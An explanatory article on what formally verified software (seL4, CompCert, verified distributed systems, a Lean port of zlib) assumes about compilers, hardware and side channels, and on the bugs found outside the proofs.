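# Compiler, hardware and side-channel failures beneath formally verified software

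## What does a proof about software assume about the layers beneath it?

Formal verification of software means proving mathematically that a program does only what its specification allows. People write the specification, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, not only those somebody thought to test. The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's designers, describes its use in autonomous aircraft and mass-produced electric cars.

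The proof about seL4 concerns a text in the programming language C and a mathematical description of a processor. The thing in the car is a chip. Quite a lot lies between the two, and it helps to have the whole path in view, from the top down:

- Source code is the text that programmers write.
- The compiler is the program that translates this text into machine instructions, with help from a linker that joins the pieces.
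- The binary is the resulting file of instructions, which the processor executes.
- Firmware is software stored in a device that starts or manages it below the operating system.
- The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the documented behaviour of the processor's instructions: what an addition leaves in which register, for instance, though not how long it takes.
- The microarchitecture consists of the caches, predictors, buffers and pipelines with which a particular chip implements its instruction set.
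- The register-transfer level (RTL) is the engineers' description of the circuit as registers and the logic between them.
- The gates come next: a synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires that connect them.
- Silicon is the physical chip that a factory makes from the netlist, and it is subject to heat, wear and radiation.

Firmware fits this order a little awkwardly because it is itself a binary running on a processor. It belongs below the kernel because it runs first and sets up the machine for the kernel.

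### The form of the theorem

The central result about the seL4 kernel is a refinement proof, which shows that every behaviour of an implementation is allowed by its specification. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) gave this proof for 8,700 lines of C. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, an executable specification defines how, and the C code is the kernel itself. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

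For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, to pick any runnable thread or to idle. The C code always picks by priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. This satisfies refinement, which requires only that the code's choice be one the specification permits.

To prove this for all possible runs, Klein and colleagues defined a relation R between the states of the detailed system and those of the abstract one. They then showed that whenever two states are related by R and the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step that leaves the two new states related by R. A run that starts in related states therefore always follows the specification, however long it lasts. The proof models user programs as steps that can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers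 malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

All these steps take place inside a hardware model, the formal description of the machine that a software proof reasons about in place of the real chip. Call the model M and the specification S. What a user of the kernel wants to know has this form:

> If the machine behaves as M describes, then every behaviour of the program on that machine is one that S allows.

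It is worth splitting this up:

1. Every behaviour of the program on M is one that S allows.
2. Every behaviour of the program on the real chip is also a behaviour of the program on M.
3. So every behaviour of the program on the real chip is one that S allows.

The proof assistant checks claim 1. No proof assistant can check claim 2, because it is about a physical object. Engineers can replace M with a more detailed model, closer to the hardware, and prove that the two agree, but they must then assume a version of claim 2 for the new model, one layer lower.

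### One axiom, and a machine that breaks it

Claim 2 may look too obvious to worry about, because much of M consists of things nobody would think to question. In the model of Klein and colleagues, memory is a function from addresses to bytes. Writing the value v to address a turns the function m into a new function m′ with two properties:

> m′(a) = v
>
> m′(b) = m(b) for every other address b

The rule that a memory address returns the value last written to it follows from how the logic defines updating a function. When the rule is applied to a physical memory chip, it is assumed without proof and could be wrong.

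Suppose a kernel writes 0 to address a to record that a program may not touch some page. A thousand instructions later, it reads a to decide whether to grant the program's request. The proof that the kernel refuses uses m(a) = 0. If a memory cell has lost its charge in the meantime and the 0 has become a 1, the kernel reads 1 and grants the request, even though it has executed every instruction correctly and the proof contains no mistake.

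The theorem is still true in this case, but its assumption about the hardware has failed, so it no longer shows whether the kernel obeys its specification. The kernel may still obey it, for example if the flipped bit is in memory that nothing reads. There is also no weaker theorem showing that a nearly correct machine gives a nearly correct kernel. One wrong bit can be harmless or give an attacker control of the whole system, and the refinement proof does not distinguish the two.

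### What seL4's developers take on trust

A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof does not check but that must work correctly for its conclusion to hold in practice. The trust boundary separates the layers a proof covers from the layers it assumes, and different projects put it in different places. In 2009, the seL4 proof covered the C code and assumed the compiler was correct. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct, but they still assume the processor works correctly.

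Few projects set out their assumptions as carefully as seL4's developers do. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven.

Some assumptions concern the kernel's own code. The developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly language in the Arm version are correct. These lines mostly handle entering and leaving the kernel and direct access to hardware. The theorem also starts from a kernel already loaded and in a consistent initial state, so it does not cover about 1,200 lines of boot code.

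The model also leaves out caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and the developers assume that the routines managing them are correct and have no effect on the memory the kernel works with. Caches hold copies of recently used memory, and the TLB holds recent address translations. Software has to flush both at the right moments, or the processor may use stale entries. Klein and colleagues kept such assumptions as weak as they could. Where a routine touches a device that they did not model, the proof allows it to change that device's state arbitrarily. About the routine that reads a fault register, which is in effect a single instruction, they assumed only that it does not change memory. They checked assumptions like this one by inspection, and relied on testing for the cache and TLB flushes.

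Virtual memory, in which hardware translates the addresses a program uses into physical ones, is a subtler case. The proof covers the kernel's use of this translation to protect programs from one another. But the kernel's own reads and writes are translated too, while the C model treats kernel memory as flat and fixed. The developers justify this by proving conditions under which the translation makes no difference, such as that every address space contains the same window onto physical memory. The proof assistant doesn't ensure that the list of conditions is complete, so the developers could have missed one.

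The model also leaves out devices that use direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. A card with a wrong address in its registers could overwrite the kernel, and the memory axiom would fail even though every chip worked correctly. A system builder must therefore do without DMA or verify the drivers that control it. Many chips have an IOMMU, which confines devices to permitted addresses, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes it into account.

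A proof about software assumes that the chip works as the model predicts, free of tampering and within its operating conditions. This assumption about hardware is the shortest to state and by far the broadest, covering everything from the instruction set down to the silicon.

The last assumption is that the model captures every channel through which information can flow, but the seL4 Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case."

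The Foundation also lists two assumptions of a different kind, that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. It considers both far less likely to cause trouble than the other seven.

### Why side channels touch only the confidentiality proof

The developers can publish an assumption they know to be false because only one of their theorems depends on it.

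A side channel is a way of learning data from an effect, such as timing, that the specification does not describe. Functional correctness and integrity, the property that nobody changes data without permission, are both claims about which values end up where. Measuring how long the kernel takes changes none of those values, so both theorems hold even if those measurements reveal secret data.

Proofs of confidentiality usually define it as noninterference, which means that what one party does or holds cannot change what another party observes. The proof compares two runs that differ only in a secret and shows that the observer's view is the same in both. But that view includes only what the model includes, and the model leaves out time. Suppose a system call takes 200 processor cycles when a secret bit is 0 and 300 when it is 1. A program with access to a timer can learn the bit on the real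 chip, even though the observer's two views are identical in the model and the theorem is true.

The seL4 developers have been open about the limits of their proofs from the start. When NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where seL4 began, presented the noninterference theorem for the C code, it noted in its slides that the theorem did not cover timing channels and required DMA to be off. The theorem does cover storage channels inside the kernel, meaning values that one program could leave behind for another to read. A proof that stops at the instruction set can't account for timing because, as Heiser points out, instruction sets leave timing out on purpose so that chips of different speeds can run the same programs.

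Caches and timing channels can threaten integrity as well as confidentiality. If bad cache management makes the processor read a stale value, the kernel may act on it, which puts integrity at risk. The hardware-management assumption, which all the theorems share, covers this case. An attacker who learns a password through a timing channel can also log in and change whatever its owner can change. The integrity theorem still holds, because the change used an existing permission, but it doesn't protect the owner from this attack.

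### Where the binary proof exists

The list of seven omits the compiler only for some versions of the kernel. The kernel's developers removed it by translation validation, which checks after each compilation that the resulting binary matches its source. The status of the best-covered version on each architecture in late 2026 is as follows.

| Architecture | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Proof reaches the binary |
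|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | announced in 2021 |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, except the fast path for common calls | no | no |

Even on 32-bit Arm, the seL4 Foundation lists binary correctness for only one board, the Sabre Lite; its other verified 32-bit versions stop at functional correctness. The Foundation's list of verified properties for RISC-V omits binary correctness, although Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced it as the first such result for any 64-bit architecture. *Proving compilation correctness*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, also describes a RISC-V toolchain. Maintenance may be part of the reason for the omission. In *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, Spinale (2025) said the checking tool still had to be adapted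 to newer versions of seL4 and the GCC compiler, with 64-bit Arm as a further goal.

Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality theorem for 64-bit Arm on 21 August 2026. The theorem is about C code, so anyone who relies on it is also trusting GCC.

### Four ways for the premise to fail

An unverified component can have a bug. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes an example from July of that year. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could keep a token for a page of memory that was no longer mapped and ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel did not check whether the page was mapped, so it faulted and crashed the whole system. Every earlier release had this flaw, including verified versions, because cache maintenance is one of the proof's assumptions. The crash therefore did not invalidate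 the proof, even though people commonly infer from the proof that the kernel cannot crash. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building systems on seL4, do not give their components the necessary authority, but any component given free memory to allocate could create a thread that had it.

The overall record fits that example. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. This is the developers' own count, but the code is public and outsiders examine it. The Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues fixed in the next release, 17.0.0, which followed an audit of code outside the proofs. An error in a processor's RTL is also a bug of this kind, because the processor design is another unverified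 component from the kernel's side. Heiser notes that nothing guarantees a chip matches its formal ISA specification.

A model can also omit an effect, so a leak can occur even when no part is defective. A chip can do everything its instruction set specifies and still have other effects, such as taking longer for one secret than for another. A famous example is Spectre, an attack that reads secrets from the traces a processor's wrong predictions leave in its cache. Fixing a line of code may close one such leak, but the theorem will not cover leaks of that kind until someone adds the missing effect to the model.

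A device can also depart from its design. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, or a worn transistor can give a wrong product for a few pairs of numbers. The RTL may be flawless, and even proved correct, but this copy of the chip no longer does what the RTL describes. The failure affects one machine, perhaps only briefly, and the same theorem still holds for the machine next to it. Confidence here has to come from measuring how often such faults occur and how many of them error-correcting memory and similar defences catch.

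Finally, an attacker can force a device to depart from its design. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, the attacker accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the rows beside them. As with the cosmic ray, the memory axiom fails, and in Heiser's words "all bets are off". A random flip could hit any of billions of bits and will usually miss the few that guard a permission, but an attacker can keep trying until one of those few flips. A fault rate measured on machines that nobody is attacking is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

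## How can a verified compiler still produce wrong code?

The compiler is the first layer below the source code, and for most versions of seL4 its correctness is still an assumption. If the compiler silently generates wrong code, the proof about the source no longer applies to the program that runs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that such a bug escapes both code review and verification.

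Makers of safety-critical software have traditionally switched off the compiler's optimisations and read the generated assembly code by hand. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes the best-known attempt, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. CompCert has since become a commercial product. In March 2026, its developers announced that it had passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. They said this was the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software from using a compiler.

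CompCert has nevertheless produced wrong code on several occasions, nearly always for reasons that its theorem allows.

### What the theorem covers

Suppose the compiler translates a source program S into a compiled program C. The theorem has this form:

> If the compiler succeeds on S, and no behaviour of S goes wrong, then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S.

A program's behaviour is what someone outside it can observe: its input and output, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. A program goes wrong when it performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler's correctness proof is a refinement proof like seL4's, with the source program in place of the specification. If somebody has proved that the source program never goes wrong and that its behaviour meets some requirement, the compiled code meets that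 requirement too.

The theorem allows the compiler to give up with an error message, and Leroy notes that a compiler that always gave up would satisfy it. If the source program S can go wrong, the theorem does not restrict the compiled code C at all.

CompCert works in passes, each of which translates the program into a slightly lower-level language. In 2009 it had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages. Leroy could prove each pass separately because refinement is transitive, so the proofs chain together. The languages are also deterministic, so a program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. Leroy therefore only had to prove that the compiled program C does whatever the source program S does, since C cannot do anything else. This is easier than proving the reverse because the proof can follow the execution of S one step at a time.

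The proved part begins after the compiler has read the source text and ends before any machine code exists. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) searched the whole path from source text to machine code for places where an error could get in. In recent versions of CompCert, that path is as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
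| Preprocessing and lexing | Expands macros and included files, and splits the text into symbols | no |
| Parsing | Builds a syntax tree | yes, apart from a small "pre-parser" |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the tree and adds types | no, though a verified type checker examines the result |
| Compilation passes | Translate and optimise the program, down to an abstract form of assembly language | yes |
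| Expansion | Replaces pseudo-instructions with real ones | no |
| Printing | Writes the instructions out as text | no |
| Assembling and linking | Outside tools such as GCC's turn the text into a binary | no |

A pseudo-instruction is a single step in the abstract assembly language that stands for several real instructions, such as copying a block of memory or setting up a stack frame, the area where a function keeps its local data. The developers left its expansion unproved partly because it is hard to express in CompCert's memory model, which treats memory as separate blocks. On a real machine, the stack is one stretch of addresses, and a program allocates a frame by subtracting from a pointer.

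CompCert's developers wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. An extractor translates this code into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler compiles the result. Users therefore trust Coq, the extractor and OCaml as well. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would hit such a bug by accident, fail to notice and so "prove" a bad optimisation correct. They knew of no extractor bug that could make CompCert miscompile a program.

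### Six CPU-years of random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports the classic test of CompCert. It introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the executables and compares checksums of their global variables. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority's, that compiler probably has a bug.

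The main difficulty is generating test programs that have only one correct meaning. The C99 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Two correct compilers could disagree about a program containing any of these. Csmith therefore analyses each fragment as it generates it, discards unsafe ones, and replaces arithmetic that might overflow with calls to functions that check first.

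Over three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently generated wrong code for some valid program. Turning optimisations off does not eliminate the risk, since two of the wrong-code bugs they found in GCC and nine in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler, appeared even at the lowest optimisation level.

In CompCert, the first silent error they found concerned a function that returns the value of this expression:

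> -1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors generated code that returned 0 because it treated a signed comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into the largest value the type can hold. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which produced a program with the wrong meaning. The verified passes then translated that program correctly. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer moved C's rules for implicit conversions into the verified part.

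Two more bugs came from the compiler's back end. To allocate a large stack frame, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field can't hold a value below −32,768. The formal model of the PowerPC instructions didn't include this limit. The assembler rejected the code, so no wrong program resulted.

Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, and CompCert had none of the optimisation-pass bugs they had found in every other compiler. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran another two million programs through versions 2.0 and 2.1, the second million with a newly added optimisation switched on. CompCert compiled them all correctly, and one of them exposed a bug in GCC, which he was using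 only as a reference, with its optimiser turned off.

This is strong evidence for the code that Csmith exercised, but weaker evidence for the rest. In 2011, for example, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or function pointers.

Unverified compilers are still much easier to break. Regehr (2026) reported that a C compiler written by Claude miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. That compiler is far from production quality, but LLVM is widely used. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes how one engineer spent more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, many of them miscompilations.

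### Errors in the last stage

A decade after the Csmith study, Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's history. Most of the bugs they found were in the last part of the compiler, which expands pseudo-instructions and prints the result.

The printing code is mainly a very long handwritten list with one entry per instruction. If an entry produces invalid assembly, the assembler rejects it before it can do harm. The dangerous mistakes produce a valid instruction that is not the intended one. CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in a single instruction, with their operands in the wrong order. If b and c are swapped, 2 × 3 + 4 becomes 2 × 4 + 3, and the program gets 11 instead of 10. In a fork of CompCert for Kalray's KVX processor, the printer wrote "and" where the compiler had chosen "nand", which inverted every bit of the result.

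Both mistakes went undetected because CompCert rarely used the instructions. It used the affected multiply-add instructions only if a programmer asked for one by name, and "nand" only for one uncommon pattern. Random testing exposed the "nand" bug.

The memory-copy operation was a worse case because the compiler also inserts it automatically to copy structures. Its expansion depends on the size and alignment of the block and on which registers hold the addresses. One bug on 64-bit Arm produced offsets that the assembler rejected. Another bug, a faulty test for whether two of the registers were the same, produced wrong code on four architectures (32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V) without any error from the compiler, assembler or linker. According to the change log of CompCert (2025), the failing cases involved addresses on the stack, and the bug was fixed in version 3.10, from November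 2021.

Monniaux and Boulmé describe a scoping error in CompCert's front end. Suppose a program has a global array t of three bytes, and a function declares its own t with four bytes and, later on the same line, an array s of size sizeof(t). By the C standard, s should have four bytes, but CompCert looked up the global t and gave s three. The verified passes then correctly compiled a program in which s has three bytes. A proof from another tool that writing four bytes to s is safe would not have applied to the program CompCert compiled.

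### How a correct proof can lead to a wrong optimisation

Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors that had done no harm yet. Pseudo-instructions often need scratch registers for intermediate values, so the formal specification of each pseudo-instruction lists the registers it clobbers (overwrites). The list is in a Coq file, while the unverified code that uses the registers is in a separate OCaml file. Developers have to keep the two in agreement by hand, and on 64-bit Arm, 32-bit Arm and RISC-V they had not always done so.

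Some pseudo-instructions, for instance, used the register that holds the return address, the place where execution continues after the current function ends. The specification did not list this register. Now suppose a developer adds a common optimisation:

1. Normally a function saves the return address at its start and restores it at its end, because any function that it calls will overwrite the register.
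2. A leaf function, which calls no other function, can skip both steps.
3. To prove this correct, the developer shows that nothing in a leaf function changes the register. According to the specification, the pseudo-instructions don't, so Coq accepts the proof.
4. On the real machine, a pseudo-instruction in the leaf function overwrites the register, and the function returns to the wrong place.

Every step of that proof would be valid. But CompCert applied the optimisation only on PowerPC, and only partially, so none of these errors seems to have led to wrong code. The change log shows corrections to the lists in versions 3.9 and 3.10.

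Errors of this kind are mistakes in the hardware model, and they have also been found elsewhere. The release notes of CompCert (2019) for version 3.5 list two, one in how the model treated register 0 in certain PowerPC memory accesses and one in how it set a status flag after x86 floating-point comparisons. In both cases the generated code was right, but the proof had compared it with a wrong specification. In the KVX fork, a special load instruction was modeled as returning 0 for any address that was invalid in CompCert's memory model. The real instruction returns 0 only if the address is invalid for the processor's memory hardware, and otherwise returns whatever is stored there.

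CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. An optimisation could therefore, in theory, delete a program's check for running out of memory and still be proved correct, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

### Was the verified part ever wrong?

Monniaux and Boulmé found no problems in the verified parts of CompCert. They add that academics give much attention to removing the extractor and the axioms from what CompCert's users must trust, although neither had caused any of the bugs in their survey. They say ordinary systematic testing could catch the errors that did occur.

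It would be an overstatement to say that the verified part has never been at fault, however.

 

The correctness theorem for CompCert 2.4 covered only programs that consist of a single file, although nearly all real C programs consist of several files joined by a linker. In *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues extended the proof to separately compiled files in less than two person-months and found two bugs in CompCert in the process.

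The first bug was in an analysis that works out which values variables can have. In an example from Seoul National University's page on the bugs, one file sets x to 1, writes 0 through a constant pointer defined in another file, and prints x + x. The pointer points to x, so the program should print 0, but when compiled with CompCert it printed 2. When compiling the first file, CompCert had no access to the pointer's value and wrongly treated x as unchanged. The analysis was part of the verified code, and its proof was correct for whole programs, but people were using it to compile files separately, which the theorem did not cover.

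The second bug was in the proof itself, which relied on a false axiom. To convert a floating-point number to a 64-bit integer, CompCert could call a helper function with a fixed name, and the proof assumed that any function it found under that name did the conversion correctly. If a program defined its own function with that name and had it return 3, CompCert converted 5.0 to 3. C reserves such names for the compiler, so a well-written program would not do this. The proof assistant accepted the theorem anyway because it does not check whether axioms are true.

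Leroy's team fixed both bugs, and since version 2.7 in 2016 the official proof has covered separate compilation. The proof still applies only if CompCert compiles every file. A program that links to a library compiled with GCC relies on both compilers following the same conventions, such as which registers hold a function's arguments, and nobody has proved that they do.

### Bugs since 2022

More recent fixes follow a similar pattern. Version 3.11, in June 2022, corrected the model of how RISC-V converts between two floating-point formats when the input is NaN ("not a number"). Version 3.14, in May 2024, replaced a wrong subtraction instruction in the code that allocates stack frames on Windows, and fixed the printing of an Arm register's name. Version 3.15, later that year, corrected the scope of parameters in functions that return function pointers. CompCert's release notes for version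 3.17, in February 2026, list errors in the elaboration of switch statements, in compile-time arithmetic, and in memory addressing on 64-bit Arm. The notes seldom record whether a bug silently produced wrong code or only caused the compiler to reject a program.

One fix from July 2023 is less typical because it involves a verified optimisation. When the last thing a function does is call another function, the compiler can discard the first function's stack frame before the call. Version 3.13 switched this off for functions that take a variable number of arguments, because the record of those arguments could go out of scope while still in use. The formal semantics probably does not represent where the record is stored, which would make this another case of a sound proof about an incomplete model.

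Monniaux and Boulmé estimate that CompCert releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. The comparison somewhat overstates CompCert's advantage because CompCert has far fewer users to report bugs, but the Csmith results, which do not depend on user reports, support the same conclusion.

### Testing what the proof trusts

The remedy that takes the least work is to test the unproved parts. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematically testing every printed instruction and every case of every expansion. They also suggest giving each case its own pseudo-instruction, so that only verified code chooses between cases. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, Gourdin and colleagues, 2023) describes combining tests with proofs while developing extensions to CompCert.

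The same approach works for other verified programs. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that was proved correct and written to run inside an operating-system kernel. The paper reports testing the checker on about 64 million deliberately damaged inputs, none of which made it crash or hang. It also explains why it tests a program that already has a proof: "Fuzzing cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts".

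AI models now write verified compilers, which makes it a practical question how much testing a proof can replace. Levine (2026) posted to the comp.compilers newsgroup the abstract of a paper on Axon, a compiler whose code and proofs Claude Code wrote in the proof assistant Lean. According to the abstract, the proofs remove any need to examine the verified code. Levine called this claim "a wee bit aggressive". CompCert's history mostly supports it for the verified code, but somebody still has to read the specifications and axioms, and test whatever comes after the last verified pass.

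### Extending the proof, or checking the output

The German company AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also sells a checking tool, Valex, for some architectures. After each compilation, Valex compares the final binary with CompCert's own version of the code, so users don't have to trust the unverified assembler and linker. It can catch only errors introduced after CompCert outputs that code. Valex is also an ordinary program with bugs. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.04* (2017) reports a fix to a wrong check on the arguments of two instructions, and its *CompCert Release 24.10* (2024) reports the removal of a false alarm.

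*CompCertELF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead extends the proof with a verified assembler that turns CompCert's assembly programs directly into object files in ELF, the standard binary format on Unix-like systems. The assembly is never printed as text, so a printing bug cannot write "and" for "nand".

The main difficulty was linking. CompCert's model treats a program as an unordered collection of definitions, whereas a real linker joins finished blocks of bytes in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues added a step that changes nothing but establishes that programs are equivalent if they differ only in the order of their definitions. This let them keep the existing proofs. But CompCertELF works only for 32-bit x86 and builds on version 3.0.1, from 2017. It also depends on a more realistic model of the stack that, as of 2022, was not part of the main version of CompCert. CakeML, a verified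 compiler for a different language, avoids the problem by generating machine code itself.

The developers of seL4 chose translation validation, which leaves the compiler itself unverified. In the general method Leroy describes, a validator compares the source with the compiled program and accepts the result only if it can establish that compilation preserved the source's meaning. No validator can decide this for every pair of programs, so it will sometimes reject correct code. An unverified compiler combined with a validator that has been proved correct gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. CompCert uses this method internally to assign variables to registers. An unverified routine proposes an assignment, and a verified check accepts or rejects it.

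Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser as saying that compiling seL4 with CompCert "would not give us a complete proof chain". The seL4 proofs are in the proof assistant Isabelle and CompCert's are in Coq, which uses a different logic. More importantly, each project has its own formal account of what C programs mean, and nobody has proved that the two accounts agree. The sizeof bug shows that a small disagreement can matter. Translation validation starts from the account of C that the seL4 proofs use and goes down to the binary, so it removes GCC, the assembler and the linker from the trusted computing base.

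The seL4 approach requires users to trust its validator. This tool translates the C code and the binary into a common form, then checks whether they match using SMT solvers, which are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. If a solver misses a mismatch, the tool can accept a bad binary, but this does harm only if GCC has miscompiled the kernel and the solver's error hides that miscompilation. In CompCert, a single wrong entry in the printer is enough to produce wrong code. However, CompCert compiles any program in its subset of C without further work, whereas the seL4 tool needs upkeep, and Regehr notes that validating optimised code is quite difficult. Both approaches compare the compiled program with a formal model of the processor's instructions, so an error in that model would affect either one.

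## Where do bugs turn up in other verified systems?

CompCert's bugs might have clustered outside the proof for reasons specific to compilers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined a different kind of software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages, and it should keep working when some of them crash. The protocols that make this possible are notoriously hard to implement.

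Fonseca and colleagues chose three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several servers. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications and wrote tests. They also built a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program under many random or hostile conditions. It duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

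They found 16 bugs. None was in the distributed protocols, although they had searched for protocol bugs in particular.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified |
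| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. It sends packets and writes files, and the proof depends on assumptions about how it does both.

### Half a request

One of the Verdi bugs shows how such an assumption fails:

1. A client sends the server a request over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins.
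2. The server calls the operating system's recv function, which returns whatever bytes have arrived so far. Suppose the request is 60 bytes long and 40 have arrived.
3. The shim layer assumes that one call returns a whole request, so it tries to decode the 40 bytes.
4. The decoding fails and the server crashes.

The fix is to buffer bytes until the request is complete. Verdi's proof covers what servers do with requests they have received and does not model partial requests.

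Nine of the 11 shim bugs made a server crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar had tried to prove only that their servers never give wrong answers, not that they keep running. But some of the bugs produced wrong answers. If Verdi could not open its backup file during recovery, perhaps because too many other files were open, it treated the file as nonexistent. It could then answer clients as if nothing had happened before the crash.

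One crash began in code generated from the verified part. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader called a recursive function to list the requests that server had missed, and ran out of stack memory. The function was correct, but the proof didn't cover its stack use.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs, but its build tool had a more alarming fault. The tool read only the first message in the verifier's report, which gave the number of errors found. If the underlying prover had crashed, that number could be zero, and the tool missed the second message, which reported the crash. IronFleet's own download triggered this fault because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

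The developers confirmed the problems but did not accept that all of them were bugs. Fonseca and colleagues had changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this filtering. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires. But Chapar sent its updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets.

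Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing toolkit, PK, which focuses on the few hundred lines where verified and unverified code meet. It catches 13 of the 16 bugs. They already knew about these bugs when they designed it, so it would probably catch a smaller share of the bugs in a new system.

The absence of protocol bugs is the more impressive result. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, there is good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code. As with seL4's binary check, an error there survives only if a second error, in the specification or verifier, hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

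### A verified compression library

AI agents now write programs together with their proofs. The chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, described how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Its main theorem is that for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level,

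> decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk given the following month, summarized the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Even apart from the size limit, the theorem is narrower than that, because it covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself compressed. A file from someone else may never have gone through lean-zip's compressor, in which case the theorem does not apply.

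In April, the blogger kirancodes reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on using a Claude agent to attack the library. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and executed the code 105,823,818 times. It found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it found a heap buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the Lean runtime. The runtime is the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as allocating memory.

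To store n bytes, the runtime allocates a block of 24 + n bytes, with the first 24 for a header. It computes the size as a 64-bit number, which can be at most 2⁶⁴ − 1; anything larger wraps around and starts again from 0. If n is itself 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

> 24 + n = 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore requests 23 bytes, too few even for the header. It then copies data from the file into this block as though it could hold 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow if its header gives the compressed size as 2⁶⁴ − 1.

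The agent also found a way to crash lean-zip. If the header gives a size of several exabytes, the sum does not wrap around, and the program runs out of memory trying to allocate the space. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing that size with the size of the file. lean-zip's archive parser did not check this, and nobody had proved any theorems about the parser.

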